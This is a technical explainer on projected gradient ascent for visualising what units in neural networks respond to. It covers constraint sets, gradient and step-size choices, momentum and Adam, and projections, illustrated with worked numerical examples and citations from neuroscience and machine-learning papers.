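# Projected Gradient Ascent for Constrained Feature Visualisation

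## Finding the input that most excites a unit

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for studying a trained neural network by constructing an input, usually an image, to which a chosen part of the network responds strongly. Projected gradient ascent is one way to construct such an image. It starts from some image, often random noise, and calculates how each pixel should change to increase the response. It changes the image slightly in that direction, moves the result back into a permitted set of images, and repeats. The researcher treats the final image as a rough picture of what that part of the network detects.

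The idea comes from neuroscience, where physiologists have long described a nerve cell by the stimulus that makes it fire most. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) begins with that experiment. The search is much easier in an artificial network, because a computer can calculate exactly how the network's response depends on every pixel.

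### Units, activations and gradients

The networks take a list of numbers x, one or more for each pixel, and pass it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases.

A unit is whatever part of the network the researcher wants to visualise. It can be a neuron, a channel (one filter applied at every position in the image), the score for a class such as "bee", or a direction in a layer's activations. The unit's response to an input x is a single number, its activation f(x).

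Which number to maximise is partly a matter of choice. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, used the weighted sum of a unit's inputs plus its bias, before the nonlinear function. In image classifiers, there is also a choice between a class's score and its probability, which the last layer calculates from all the class scores using a formula called softmax. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximised the score because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Nguyen and colleagues see the probability's dependence on other classes as an advantage. An image built to raise the "hartebeest" score will probably also raise the "impala" score, since the animals look alike, so it may show little that is specific to the hartebeest. Researchers can therefore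 use the score to find what excites a unit at all, or the probability to find what excites it more than its neighbours.

The gradient g is the list of derivatives of f with respect to each component of the input. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.02, that pixel's entry in g is about 2. For a small change d to the whole image,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g·d,

where g·d multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Among all small changes of a given length, the one that points along g raises this estimate most.

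Feature visualisation and training both use backpropagation to compute gradients. Training takes derivatives with respect to the weights and updates them, whereas feature visualisation takes derivatives with respect to the input and updates the input. The trained weights must stay fixed because changing them would change the network being studied. Enlarging the weights that feed the unit, for example, could raise its activation, but the result would describe a different network.

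A researcher could avoid gradients by running many images through the network and keeping those that excite the unit most. Erhan and colleagues considered this first, but found it unclear how many images to keep and how to combine them, and hard to tell by inspection which part of an image caused the response. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a picture of a bird on a branch excites a unit, the cause could be the bird or the branch. The collection may also lack the most informative images. Constructing the input avoids the need for a collection, but introduces a difficulty that real photographs do not have.

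### Why the search needs a limit

Consider a ReLU network without biases, and multiply its input by a positive number a. The first layer's weighted sums all grow by the factor a. ReLU passes the factor on, since max(0, az) = a·max(0, z) whenever a is positive. The second layer therefore receives a times its former input, and the same argument carries the factor through every later layer to the unit. Hence

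f(ax) = a·f(x) for every a > 0.

If an image gives an activation of 2, the same image gives 20 at ten times the contrast and 2,000 at a thousand times. The activation has no maximum, so a search for one can keep raising the contrast forever without showing anything new about the pattern that excites the unit.

In a network with biases, multiplying the input by a has the same effect as dividing every bias by a and then multiplying the activation by a. As a grows, the divided biases approach zero, so the activation still grows without bound for any image whose activation would be positive without the biases.

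In a network built from the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), by contrast, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the weighted sum that reaches a unit in the second layer or higher has an upper limit. But the activation may approach its upper limit only as the input grows without bound, and then there is again no best input.

The same problem arises in models of neurons. Dayan and Abbott (2000), in *Neural Encoding II*, estimate a neuron's firing rate as a weighted sum of earlier stimulus values, and they call a constraint "essential" because such a sum has no upper bound. They fix the stimulus energy, which is the integral of the squared stimulus over the trial. The stimulus that maximises the estimated rate is then proportional to the weights.

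Real neurons saturate, but many fire more when a stimulus gains contrast, as DiMattina and Zhang (2013) note in their review, *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*. They also describe a theorem about layered models in which every neuron's output increases with its input, no layer has more neurons than the one before it, and the weight matrices are non-degenerate. In these models, the gradient of the response is never zero, so the response cannot peak in the interior of the permitted set, and the best stimulus lies on the boundary. If the limit is a maximum energy, the best stimulus uses all of it. ReLU networks fall partly outside the theorem because ReLU is flat for negative inputs. In the bias-free case, however, the scaling argument gives the same result, because raising the contrast of any image that has a positive activation and lies inside the limit increases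 its activation.

### The constrained problem and the loop

The remedy is to fix in advance a set C of inputs that the search may return, and to pose the problem as

maximise f(x) over all x in C.

C might contain all images with a given norm ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, or all images whose pixels lie between two bounds. If f is continuous, and C is bounded and includes its boundary, then a largest activation exists.

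A global maximum can be hard to find. It is a point of C where f is at least as high as anywhere else in C, whereas at a local maximum f only has to be at least as high as at nearby points of C. Take f(x) = x₁² + 0.2x₁ on the unit circle, where x₁² + x₂² = 1. At (1, 0) the value is 1.2, the highest on the circle. At (−1, 0) it is only 0.8, but any small move along the circle lowers f, so a search that takes only small uphill steps cannot leave that point. Deep networks give functions with far more complicated shapes, and a method that uses only the gradient at its current point cannot confirm that it has found the global maximum.

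Projected gradient ascent searches for a local maximum with a five-line loop. P projects a point onto the nearest point of C, and η is the step size. The user chooses the tolerance ε and the maximum number of rounds T beforehand.

```
1  start:       choose x in C
2  gradient:    g ← gradient of f at x
3  step:        y ← x + ηg
4  projection:  x′ ← P(y)
5  stop?        if f(x′) − f(x) ≤ ε, or after T rounds, return the
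                better of x and x′; otherwise x ← x′, go to line 2
```

Lines 2 and 3 run without the limit, and line 4 restores it. A small example shows how they work together. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, let C be the unit circle, start at (1, 0), and set η = 1. The activation at the start is 3. The gradient is (3, 4) at every point, so the step leads to (1 + 3, 0 + 4) = (4, 4), which is outside the circle, √32 ≈ 5.66 from the centre. The nearest point on the circle lies in the same direction from the centre, so dividing by 5.66 gives (0.707, 0.707), where the activation is 4.95.

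The true maximum is at (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5. This point is the gradient scaled to length 1, which agrees with Dayan and Abbott's result that the best stimulus is proportional to the weights. Two more rounds bring the loop very close to this point.

| Round | After the step | After the projection | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (1, 0) | 3.000 |
| 1 | (4, 4) | (0.707, 0.707) | 4.950 |
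| 2 | (3.707, 4.707) | (0.619, 0.786) | 4.999 |
| 3 | (3.619, 4.786) | (0.603, 0.798) | 5.000 |

Without line 4, the same three steps would reach (4, 4), (7, 8) and (10, 12), with activations of 28, 53 and 78, and the activation would keep rising by 25 a round. The direction of these points would also approach (0.6, 0.8), but more slowly than with line 4, because each step adds the same gradient to a longer vector.

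In the first layer of a network, a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the weights directly give the input that most excites it. Deeper in the network, the gradient changes from one image to the next, so the projected gradient ascent loop becomes useful.

### Where the method comes from

Experimenters adjusted stimuli step by step to increase a neuron's response long before anyone applied the idea to deep networks. DiMattina and Zhang describe early work on the frog's visual system that used a procedure called ALOPEX. Because the gradient of a living neuron's response cannot be computed, the procedure made random changes to the stimulus, correlated them with changes in the firing rate, and used the correlations to choose the next stimulus.

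The constraint of fixed energy has its own history. Stork and Levinson (1982), in *Receptive fields and the optimal stimulus*, are the source that Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, cite for it. Berkes and Wiskott studied model neurons whose response is a quadratic function,

q(x) = ½xᵀHx + bᵀx + c,

where the matrix H weights products of pairs of pixels, the vector b weights single pixels, and c is a constant. They looked for the input of norm r that maximises q, a problem they could solve exactly, without gradient steps. On model neurons derived from 16 × 16 patches of natural images, the answer was almost always a Gabor wavelet, a striped pattern that fades towards its edges. Neurons in the primary visual cortex prefer similar patterns.

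Their analysis also shows that the best input can depend heavily on the limit r. When r is very small, the linear term dominates and the best input looks like b. When r is very large, the quadratic term dominates and the best input is the leading eigenvector of H, which may be an entirely different pattern. Berkes and Wiskott usually set r to the average norm of the input data, so that the result would be comparable with a typical input. (The choice matters less in a ReLU network without biases, because doubling the norm doubles the contrast of the best image without changing its pattern.) They warn that even with a typical norm, the optimal stimulus can lie in a region that real inputs rarely reach, and that other stimuli may then account for more of what the neuron does in practice.

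Erhan and colleagues carried the problem over to deep networks in 2009. With the trained weights fixed, they looked for

x* = arg max f(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

that is, the input of norm ρ with the highest activation, and they named the technique activation maximization. They tried it on two kinds of network, deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders, trained on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. For a unit in the second or third layer, they drew each pixel of the first image at random between 0 and 1, computed the gradient, and took a step along it. After every step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the examples in the dataset, and they continued until the activation had almost stopped rising. To their surprise, most of the nine random starts that they tried for a unit led to roughly the same pattern.

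They call this procedure "simple gradient ascent". The rescaling makes it something more specific. The images of norm ρ form a sphere, and the nearest point of a sphere to any point other than its centre lies in the same direction from the centre, so rescaling an image to norm ρ is exactly a projection onto that sphere. The update rule of 2009 is therefore

x ← ρ(x + ηg)/‖x + ηg‖,

which is lines 2 to 4 of the loop with the sphere as C, and the same arithmetic that took (4, 4) to (0.707, 0.707).

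Later work kept the objective but often dropped the norm constraint. Nguyen and colleagues state the problem without any constraint and report that the unconstrained search often produces high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognisable. Most of the remedies they survey penalise or smooth this noise. Zhu and Cangelosi also omit the norm constraint when they apply the technique to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They run 1,000 steps of gradient ascent, adjusting the image's frequency components instead of its pixels to suppress noise. A fixed norm prevents runaway contrast but not noise, because most images with a given norm are noise.

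## The gradient step

Lines 2 and 3 of the loop turn the current image x into a new point y = x + ηg. Computing the gradient g takes two passes through the network. The forward pass computes each layer's output, ending with the activation f(x). The backward pass works from the unit back to the pixels, multiplying by each layer's derivatives, and produces one number for each pixel. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) gives the same procedure without a projection.

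A network with two pixels and two hidden ReLU neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 3x₂)

f = h₁ + 2h₂

At x = (1, 0.5) the two weighted sums are 2.5 and −0.5, so h₁ = 2.5, h₂ = 0 and f = 2.5. In the backward pass, f has derivative 1 with respect to h₁. That neuron is active, so its weights (2, 1) enter the gradient unchanged. The derivative with respect to h₂ is 2, but ReLU is flat at −0.5, so the backward pass multiplies it by zero. The gradient is therefore (2, 1). With η = 0.1, the step moves x to (1.2, 0.6), where f = 3.0.

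The second neuron has the larger weight in f but doesn't affect the step. The gradient (2, 1) points the same way as x, so rescaling y to the norm of x, about 1.12, gives x again, and the loop stays at an activation of 2.5. It never reaches (0.70, −0.87), an image of the same norm with an activation of 7.16.

### Flat regions and the choice of objective

If f is the output of a ReLU neuron and the first image gives it a negative weighted sum, the neuron is inactive. Every entry of the gradient g is then zero, so no step size η moves the image. Differentiating the pre-activation, which is the weighted sum before the ReLU, avoids this because a sum of −3 can still rise to −2.

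Maximising the pre-activation also helps with sigmoid units. The slope of a sigmoid is s(1 − s), where s is its output. The slope is 0.25 at a weighted sum of 0, about 0.0066 at 5 and about 0.000045 at 10, so a saturated unit has almost no gradient. Erhan and colleagues maximised the pre-activation, which keeps the unit's own sigmoid out of the gradient, but the sigmoids of earlier layers remain. Their formula for a second-layer unit multiplies each first-layer neuron's weights by that neuron's s(1 − s), so a saturated neuron contributes almost nothing to the sum, much like h₂ above.

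The usual objective for a channel is the mean of its outputs over all positions in the image. Its gradient is the mean of the gradients at those positions, so one active position is enough to start the search. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) used this mean in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* to visualise networks that control robot arms.

With classes, the gradient gives a further reason to prefer the score to the probability. Write z for the scores and p for the softmax probabilities. Then

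gradient of p_c = p_c × (gradient of z_c − Σᵢ pᵢ × gradient of zᵢ).

When p_c is close to 0, the factor in front makes the expression tiny. When p_c is close to 1, the sum almost equals the gradient of z_c, so the bracket is close to zero. Taking the logarithm of p_c fixes only the first problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a classifier of small photographs whose scores were so large that almost every entry in the gradient of the log-probability came out as exactly zero. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

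Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, tried maximising the class score and, separately, the softmax probability, and got poor pictures from the probability. They attributed this to the probability's dependence on the other classes' scores. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better pictures from the score, but they suspect that softmax may just be hard to optimise through. A reformulation intended to make the optimisation easier did not help them, so the cause is still unclear.

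Choosing the right objective does not help with inactive neurons in the middle of the network. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) address this problem in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*. They leave the network's activations unchanged but compute the gradient as if each ReLU had a small positive slope for negative inputs. In the two-pixel network, a slope of 0.1 would change the gradient at (1, 0.5) from (2, 1) to (2.2, 0.4). This turns the step towards the region where h₂ is active, and from there the loop can climb to 7.16.

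On ResNet18, a standard image classifier, modifying the gradient raised the mean class score from about 40 to about 50 after 10 steps, and from about 300 to about 330 after 500. When Linse and colleagues also blurred and rotated the image slightly at each step, scores were much lower overall, but the modification gave a larger relative gain, from about 100 to about 130 after 500 steps. The drawback is that the modified gradient is no longer the gradient of f. With a backward slope of 0.3, far above the best range, the visualisation for the class "poncho" showed something like animal faces.

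### Three directions

The raw gradient g is only one of the uphill directions. A change d to the image has an expected gain of g·d, so the steepest direction is the d of a given size that makes g·d largest. That direction depends on how we measure the size of d.

Suppose first that d may have an L2 norm (the ordinary length ‖d‖) of at most η. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

g·d ≤ ‖g‖ ‖d‖ ≤ η‖g‖,

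with equality when d = ηg/‖g‖. The best change is the gradient divided by its norm and multiplied by η.

Now suppose that no pixel may change by more than η. Each pixel contributes gᵢdᵢ to the gain, and this is largest when dᵢ is η or −η, whichever matches the sign of gᵢ. So the best change is d = η sign(g), and the gain is η times the sum of the |gᵢ|. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced this step to make adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that a person hardly notices but that cause a classifier to give the wrong answer.

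For a gradient g = (3, 4) and step size η = 1, the raw step is (3, 4), the normalised step is (0.6, 0.8) and the sign step is (1, 1). The raw step is five times as long as the normalised one. In an image, the raw step can change a few pixels much more than the rest, whereas the sign step changes a pixel with a derivative of 0.001 as much as one with a derivative of 10.

The meaning of η depends on the type of step. A raw step has length η‖g‖, so doubling the weights that feed the unit doubles the step, and a good η for one unit may be useless for another, though Erhan and colleagues found that a single value worked for all the units in a layer. A normalised step has length η whatever the scale of the gradient. A sign step changes each pixel by η, except where the derivative is zero.

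Even a normalised η can only be interpreted relative to the image size. Linse and colleagues used η = 25 on images with 3 × 224 × 224 values between −1 and 1, a root-mean-square change of 0.064 per value. Dai and colleagues used η = 0.1 for 20 rounds. For an image the size of their robots' camera frames, 3 × 64 × 64, all 20 steps together can move the image a distance of at most 2, while the initial random noise has a norm of about 64. Any large change to that noise must come from the blurring, scaling and shifting that they also apply in each round.

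A raw step shrinks as the image approaches a peak in the interior of C, because the gradient shrinks. Normalised and sign steps keep their full size and jump back and forth over the peak unless η falls. On a sphere, the normalised step causes less trouble because the gradient at a maximum points straight outwards, so the projection cancels the step.

A sign step can move an image away from the constrained maximum. Take f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ on the unit circle again, and start at the maximum, (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5. A sign step with η = 1 leads to (1.6, 1.8), and rescaling gives (0.664, 0.747), where the activation is 4.98. Further steps approach (0.707, 0.707), where it is 4.95. The activation falls further below the maximum when the derivatives differ more in size. For a weighted sum of many pixels whose weights follow a normal distribution around zero, sign steps settle at about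 80% of the maximum. If both pixels in the first example must instead lie between −1 and 1, sign steps lead to the maximum, which is at the corner (1, 1).

The choice of distance also affects how the picture looks. Olah and colleagues report that the sign direction increases high-frequency noise. They prefer a distance in which the frequencies and colours of natural images vary independently and by equal amounts, and the steepest direction under it contains less noise. Edgar Walker and colleagues filtered the gradient for a similar reason when they visualised models of mouse neurons. Changing the distance does not move the maxima, but it can change which of them the search reaches.

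### How far a step turns the image

On a sphere of radius ρ the contrast is fixed, so the only thing a step can change is the direction of x. Split the gradient into a radial part along x, equal to g·x/ρ, and the tangential gradient at right angles to it. After the step, the point lies ρ + η × (radial part) along the old direction and η × ‖tangential gradient‖ to the side. Rescaling does not alter the angle, so

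tan(angle) = η‖tangential gradient‖ / (ρ + η × radial part).

In the first round of the earlier example, with ρ = 1, the radial part of the gradient is 3 and the tangential part is 4. At η = 1, the tangent of the turning angle is 4/(1 + 3) = 1, so the image turns by 45°, from (1, 0) to (0.707, 0.707).

With ρ = 10, a tangential part of 3 and a radial part of 4, the turn grows with η as follows.

| η | Tangent of the angle | Turn |
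|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 / 10.4 | 1.7° |
| 1 | 3 / 14 | 12.1° |
| 10 | 30 / 50 | 31.0° |
| 100 | 300 / 410 | 36.2° |
| No limit | 3 / 4 | 36.9° |

No step, however large, turns the image by more than 36.9°, because that is the angle between x and g. As η grows, x matters less and less in the sum x + ηg, and the update approaches

x ← ρg/‖g‖,

which throws away the old image and keeps only the gradient there. For a weighted sum of pixels this reaches the maximum in one round. In a deep network the gradient at x may say little about the function 36.9° away.

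Large steps are more dangerous when the radial part is negative, which means that raising the contrast would lower the activation. With −4 in place of 4, the turn is 26.6° at η = 1 and 90° at η = 2.5, and it approaches 143.1° as η grows, most of the way to the negative of the image. In a ReLU network without biases, the radial part cannot be negative while the unit is active, because f(ax) = a·f(x) makes it equal to f(x)/ρ. For a given η and tangential gradient, the turn therefore gets smaller as the activation rises.

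### Step-size rules

A single pixel is enough to show what can go wrong. Let the pixel lie between 0 and 1, and let f(x) = −5(x − 0.3)², which has its peak at 0.3. The gradient is −10(x − 0.3). Starting from 0.5 with a fixed η of 0.1, the loop lands on the peak in one step. With a fixed η of 0.3, it steps to −0.1, which the projection moves to 0, then to 0.9, then back to 0, and it alternates between 0 and 0.9 for ever. (How small η has to be depends on how fast the gradient changes.)

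A decreasing step size fixes this without any knowledge of f. With η = 0.3/√t in round t, the pixel goes from 0.5 to 0, 0.64, 0.05, 0.42 and 0.26, and approaches 0.3. Proofs often assume such a schedule, but *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) observes that a decay this fast usually performs poorly in practice.

Backtracking checks each step before accepting it. If the projected point has no higher activation than x, the program halves η and tries again from x with the same gradient. Each retry takes one more forward pass. In the example, η = 0.3 would lower f from −0.2 to −0.45, so the program tries 0.15, which gives the point 0.2 and raises f to −0.05. Stricter versions require f to rise by a minimum amount proportional to the distance moved.

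Croce and Hein's rule, Auto-PGD, also halves η, but it bases each decision on several rounds. The user sets only the total number of rounds. For 100 rounds, the program checks progress after rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised f. It also halves η if the best value has not improved since the last check and η was left unchanged at that check, which breaks cycles like the one between 0 and 0.9. After every halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The first step size is twice the radius of the permitted set, so the search covers a wide area in early rounds and refines the best point in later ones.

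Croce and Hein designed the rule for adversarial attacks, which run the same loop near a photograph to find an image that the classifier gets wrong. With the standard loss, the rule beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 classifiers. Researchers still use it, for example to test a new kind of defence in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The rule doesn't require the starting image to be a photograph, but feature visualisation usually starts from noise and searches a much larger set, so the margin may be different there.

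### Momentum and Adam

Many programs replace the gradient with a velocity v that accumulates past gradients:

v ← βv + g, then y ← x + ηv,

with β often set to 0.9. Under a constant gradient the velocity builds up to ten times the gradient, which speeds up a long climb. But the projection corrects only x, and v still contains the push that carried x out of C.

Suppose a pixel has reached its upper bound of 1 under a constant gradient of 1, so its velocity is 10. Changes to other pixels then make its gradient −1. Its velocity over the next seven rounds is 8, 6.2, 4.6, 3.1, 1.8, 0.6 and −0.4. The pixel stays at 1 for the first six of these rounds, even though darkening it would raise the activation.

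Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner make this objection to clipping in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), but their measurements suggest that the harm can be small. They looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier of handwritten digits give a chosen wrong answer, using 10,000 rounds of an optimiser with momentum. With one of their best objectives, the average size of the change was 3.41 when they clipped the image after each step, 3.47 when they replaced the pixels with variables that cannot leave the box, and 4.11 when they put the clipping inside the objective. Clipping might do more harm in a short run, because 10,000 rounds leave ample time to make up for a few lost ones.

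Croce and Hein avoid the problem by building momentum from permitted points only. They first take an ordinary projected step from x to z = P(x + ηg), and then compute

x′ = P(x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x_old)),

where x_old is the previous image. A pixel that stayed at its bound in the last round did not move, so its term x − x_old is zero and it has no stored push.

Carlini and Wagner used the Adam optimiser. For each pixel, Adam keeps a running average u of the squared gradient and divides the pixel's velocity, here a running average of the gradient, by √u. This makes the steps for pixels with small gradients larger than they would be without the division. Under a constant gradient, the velocity settles at the gradient and √u at its absolute value, so Adam's step becomes the sign step. On a sphere, it then has the same false resting point as the sign step.

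The remedy is to measure distance in the projection with the same weights as in the step. Reddi and colleagues define the projection of a point y as the x′ in C that minimises

Σᵢ √uᵢ (x′ᵢ − yᵢ)².

In the circle example, the weights are 3 and 4. The step still goes from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.6, 1.8), but the nearest point on the circle in the weighted distance is now (0.6, 0.8), so the maximum is a resting point again. On a sphere, the solution is x′ᵢ = √uᵢ yᵢ/(√uᵢ + λ), and the program has to search for the one number λ that gives x′ the norm ρ.

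None of this is necessary for a box constraint. The sum splits into one term per pixel, and *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) notes that in one dimension a positive weight does not change which permitted value is nearest. Ordinary clipping is therefore the correct projection for Adam, so the box is the easier constraint to combine with it.

### Random shifts as gradient noise

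Olah and colleagues change the image slightly at random before each step. They shift it by up to 16 pixels, scale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5° and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. The search then favours images that excite the unit under all these changes. Its objective is the average

F(x) = mean of f(τ(x)) over random transformations τ,

and the gradient of f(τ(x)) for one random τ is a noisy estimate of the gradient of F. The estimate is right on average, and averaging over k independent draws reduces its typical error by a factor of √k, at k times the cost.

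Averaging gradients over shifted copies of the image removes some kinds of fine noise. Many networks skip pixels between filter positions or merge neighbouring ones, and Olah and colleagues show that this leaves a checkerboard in the gradient. The checkerboard is fixed to the network's pixel grid, so it doesn't move with the image. If the program shifts the image by one pixel, computes the gradient and shifts the result back, a checkerboard row of 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes −1, 1, −1, 1, which cancels the original row when the two gradients are averaged. A pattern that belongs to the image, such as the edge of an eye, moves with the image and lines up again when the gradient is shifted back, so it remains in the average.

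Dai and colleagues' program instead replaces the image with a scaled and shifted copy before each step and never undoes the change. The image therefore drifts from step to step, and the steps do not follow the gradient of one fixed F.

Noise also affects the choice of η. With a fixed step, the image keeps moving around a maximum after reaching it, and only a smaller step or more averaging reduces this movement. Changing gradients can cause larger errors with Adam. Reddi and colleagues construct an example with a single number constrained to lie between −1 and 1. On every third step, the gradient pulls the number towards −1 with a strength C greater than 2, and on the other steps it pulls towards +1 with strength 1. The average pull is towards −1, but Adam with a suitably short memory divides the strong pull by almost C and ends up at +1, the worst allowed point.

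Their variant AMSGrad divides by the root of the largest u so far, so a rare strong gradient has a lasting effect on the step size. (*On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* found a flaw in its convergence proof.) Random shifts that only occasionally produce a strong gradient could in principle cause the same problem for Adam. Olah and colleagues nevertheless made their pictures with ordinary Adam, at a learning rate of 0.05 for 2,560 steps.

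## The projection step and the constraint sets in use

Line 4 of the loop takes the point y = x + ηg, which usually lies outside the permitted set C, and replaces it with the nearest point of C:

P(y) = the x in C with the smallest ‖x − y‖.

A nearest point exists whenever C is non-empty and closed, meaning that C includes its boundary. A disc without its rim has no point nearest to a y outside it, because for every point in the disc, another is closer to y.

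The nearest point is unique if C is also convex, which means that the straight line between any two points of C stays inside C. Suppose two different points of C were both nearest to y. Their midpoint would also lie in C. But y and the two points form a triangle with two equal sides, and the middle of the base is closer to y than either end, so neither point could have been nearest.

A sphere is not convex, because the line segment between two of its points passes through the inside. Every point y other than the centre still has a single nearest point on the sphere, but the centre is at the same distance ρ from all of them. Bauschke, Bui and Wang (2017), in *Projecting onto the intersection of a cone and a sphere*, therefore define the projection as a set of points, which may have more than one member. A program that projects by rescaling the image will divide by zero if the image is all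 zeros. Projection onto a sphere can also move two points near the centre much further apart, which projection onto a convex set never does. On the unit circle, (0.01, 0) projects to (1, 0) and (−0.01, 0) projects to (−1, 0), so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 2, the largest possible on the circle.

### Six constraint sets

In this table n is the number of pixel values, and ȳ is the mean of y.

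| Constraint set | P(y) | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius ρ | y if ‖y‖ ≤ ρ, otherwise ρy/‖y‖ | Lowers the contrast if it is too high |
| Sphere of radius ρ | ρy/‖y‖ | Raises or lowers the contrast |
| Pixel box from l to u | min(u, max(l, yᵢ)) for each pixel | Flattens extreme pixels to the darkest or brightest value |
| Fixed mean m and contrast s | m + s√n (y − ȳ)/‖y − ȳ‖ | Cancels any change in overall brightness |
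| Ball of radius ρ around an image c | c + (projection of y − c onto the ball around zero) | Keeps the picture close to c |
| Fixed Fourier magnitudes | Keep each phase, replace each magnitude | Fixes the balance of coarse and fine detail |

The first five projections take a few passes over the pixels, which is little computation compared with the forward and backward passes through a network. The last takes two fast Fourier transforms, whose running time is proportional to n log n.

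Constraining the input to a ball or to a sphere gives different optima when the activation peaks inside the ball. For example, f(x) = −(x₁ − 0.3)² − x₂² is highest at (0.3, 0). The loop can stop there if C is the unit disc, but if C is the unit circle it has to continue to (1, 0), where the activation is −0.49. Berkes and Wiskott's quadratic neurons have such an interior peak when every eigenvalue of H is negative. Berkes and Wiskott suggest that this peak could replace the best stimulus on the sphere if it lies where real inputs are common.

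Papers do not always distinguish the ball from the sphere. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes movies optimised for model retinal neurons. It gives the constraint as a norm of at most 30, which defines a ball, but its formula rescales every movie to a norm of exactly 30, which is projection onto a sphere.

**Pixel box.** Unlike rescaling, clipping does not preserve the ratios between pixels. In the box [0, 1]², the point (4, 1) becomes (1, 1), which loses the information that the first pixel was four times as bright as the second. The advantage of the box is that a screen can display every image in it.

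**Fixed mean and contrast.** Contrast is the root-mean-square (RMS) deviation of the pixels from their mean. Take four pixels (5, 3, 1, 3), a target mean of 0.5 and a target contrast of 0.25. Subtracting the mean of 3 gives (2, 0, −2, 0), whose contrast is 1.414. Multiplying by 0.25/1.414 and adding 0.5 gives (0.854, 0.5, 0.146, 0.5). This is a true projection because the n-pixel images with mean m and contrast s form a sphere of radius s√n around a uniform grey image, within the flat set of images with mean m. The projection fails only for a uniform image, which has zero contrast. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) restored a mean of 0 and a contrast of 0.25 after each step when they optimised images for model neurons.

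**Ball around a given image.** To project onto a ball centred on an image c, the formula moves c to the origin, projects, and moves back, as *Machine Learning Optimization Algorithms & Portfolio Allocation* (2019) shows for any norm. Adversarial attacks use this set with a photograph as c. The norm determines what kind of change survives the projection. Suppose the gradient step has changed three pixels of c by (3, 1, 0.5), and the limit is 2.

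| Limit of 2 on | Change after projection |
|---|---|
| The L2 norm | (1.87, 0.62, 0.31) |
| The largest change to any pixel | (2, 1, 0.5) |
| The sum of the absolute changes | (2, 0, 0) |

The L2 limit shrinks all changes by the same factor, and the limit on the largest change clips only the first pixel. The limit on the sum subtracts the same amount, here 1, from every absolute change and sets any change smaller than that to zero. It therefore tends to leave a few isolated pixels changed and the rest of the photograph untouched.

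**Fixed Fourier magnitudes.** The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine stripes. Each wave has a complex coefficient whose magnitude is the wave's strength and whose phase is its position. *The Mermin fixed point*, a paper on reconstructing objects from measured wave strengths, describes the projection as transforming the image, rescaling each coefficient to the required magnitude, and transforming back. For example, 3 + 4i has magnitude 5, so it becomes 6 + 8i if the required magnitude is 10. The result is the nearest image with the required magnitudes, in pixels as well as in coefficients, because the transform, suitably scaled, preserves distances.

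Each coefficient has to lie on a circle, and *A unified evaluation of iterative projection algorithms for phase retrieval* points out that a circle is not a convex set. According to *Relaxed Averaged Alternating Reflections for Diffraction Imaging*, this is why the classical convergence results do not carry over. A coefficient of exactly zero has no phase to keep, so its new phase is arbitrary, as *Phase Retrieval with Random Phase Illumination* (2012) notes. The same ambiguity occurs when projecting from the centre of the sphere, but here it can arise separately for each coefficient.

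Fixing the magnitudes is much stricter than fixing the norm. The sum of the squared magnitudes determines the norm, so every permitted image lies on one sphere, and the search can only change the phases of the waves. An image of 448 × 448 pixels has 200,704 pixel values, but *The Mermin fixed point* counts only 100,350 independent phases.

Optimising only the phases also keeps the image in this set, without a projection step. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes this approach for model neurons from V4, a higher visual area, using magnitudes averaged over 10,000 photographs. The feature-visualisation method MACO also optimises only phases.

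### Choosing the radius

Published radii look very different. Paria, Santara and colleagues (2016), in *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition*, define a unit's visualisation as the input of norm 1 that excites it most. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) also uses norm 1 to visualise a neuron that responds to faces, and sets the step size by line search. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports norms of 12 for neurons in the primary visual cortex and 40 for those in V4. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* reports a limit of 50 for videos.

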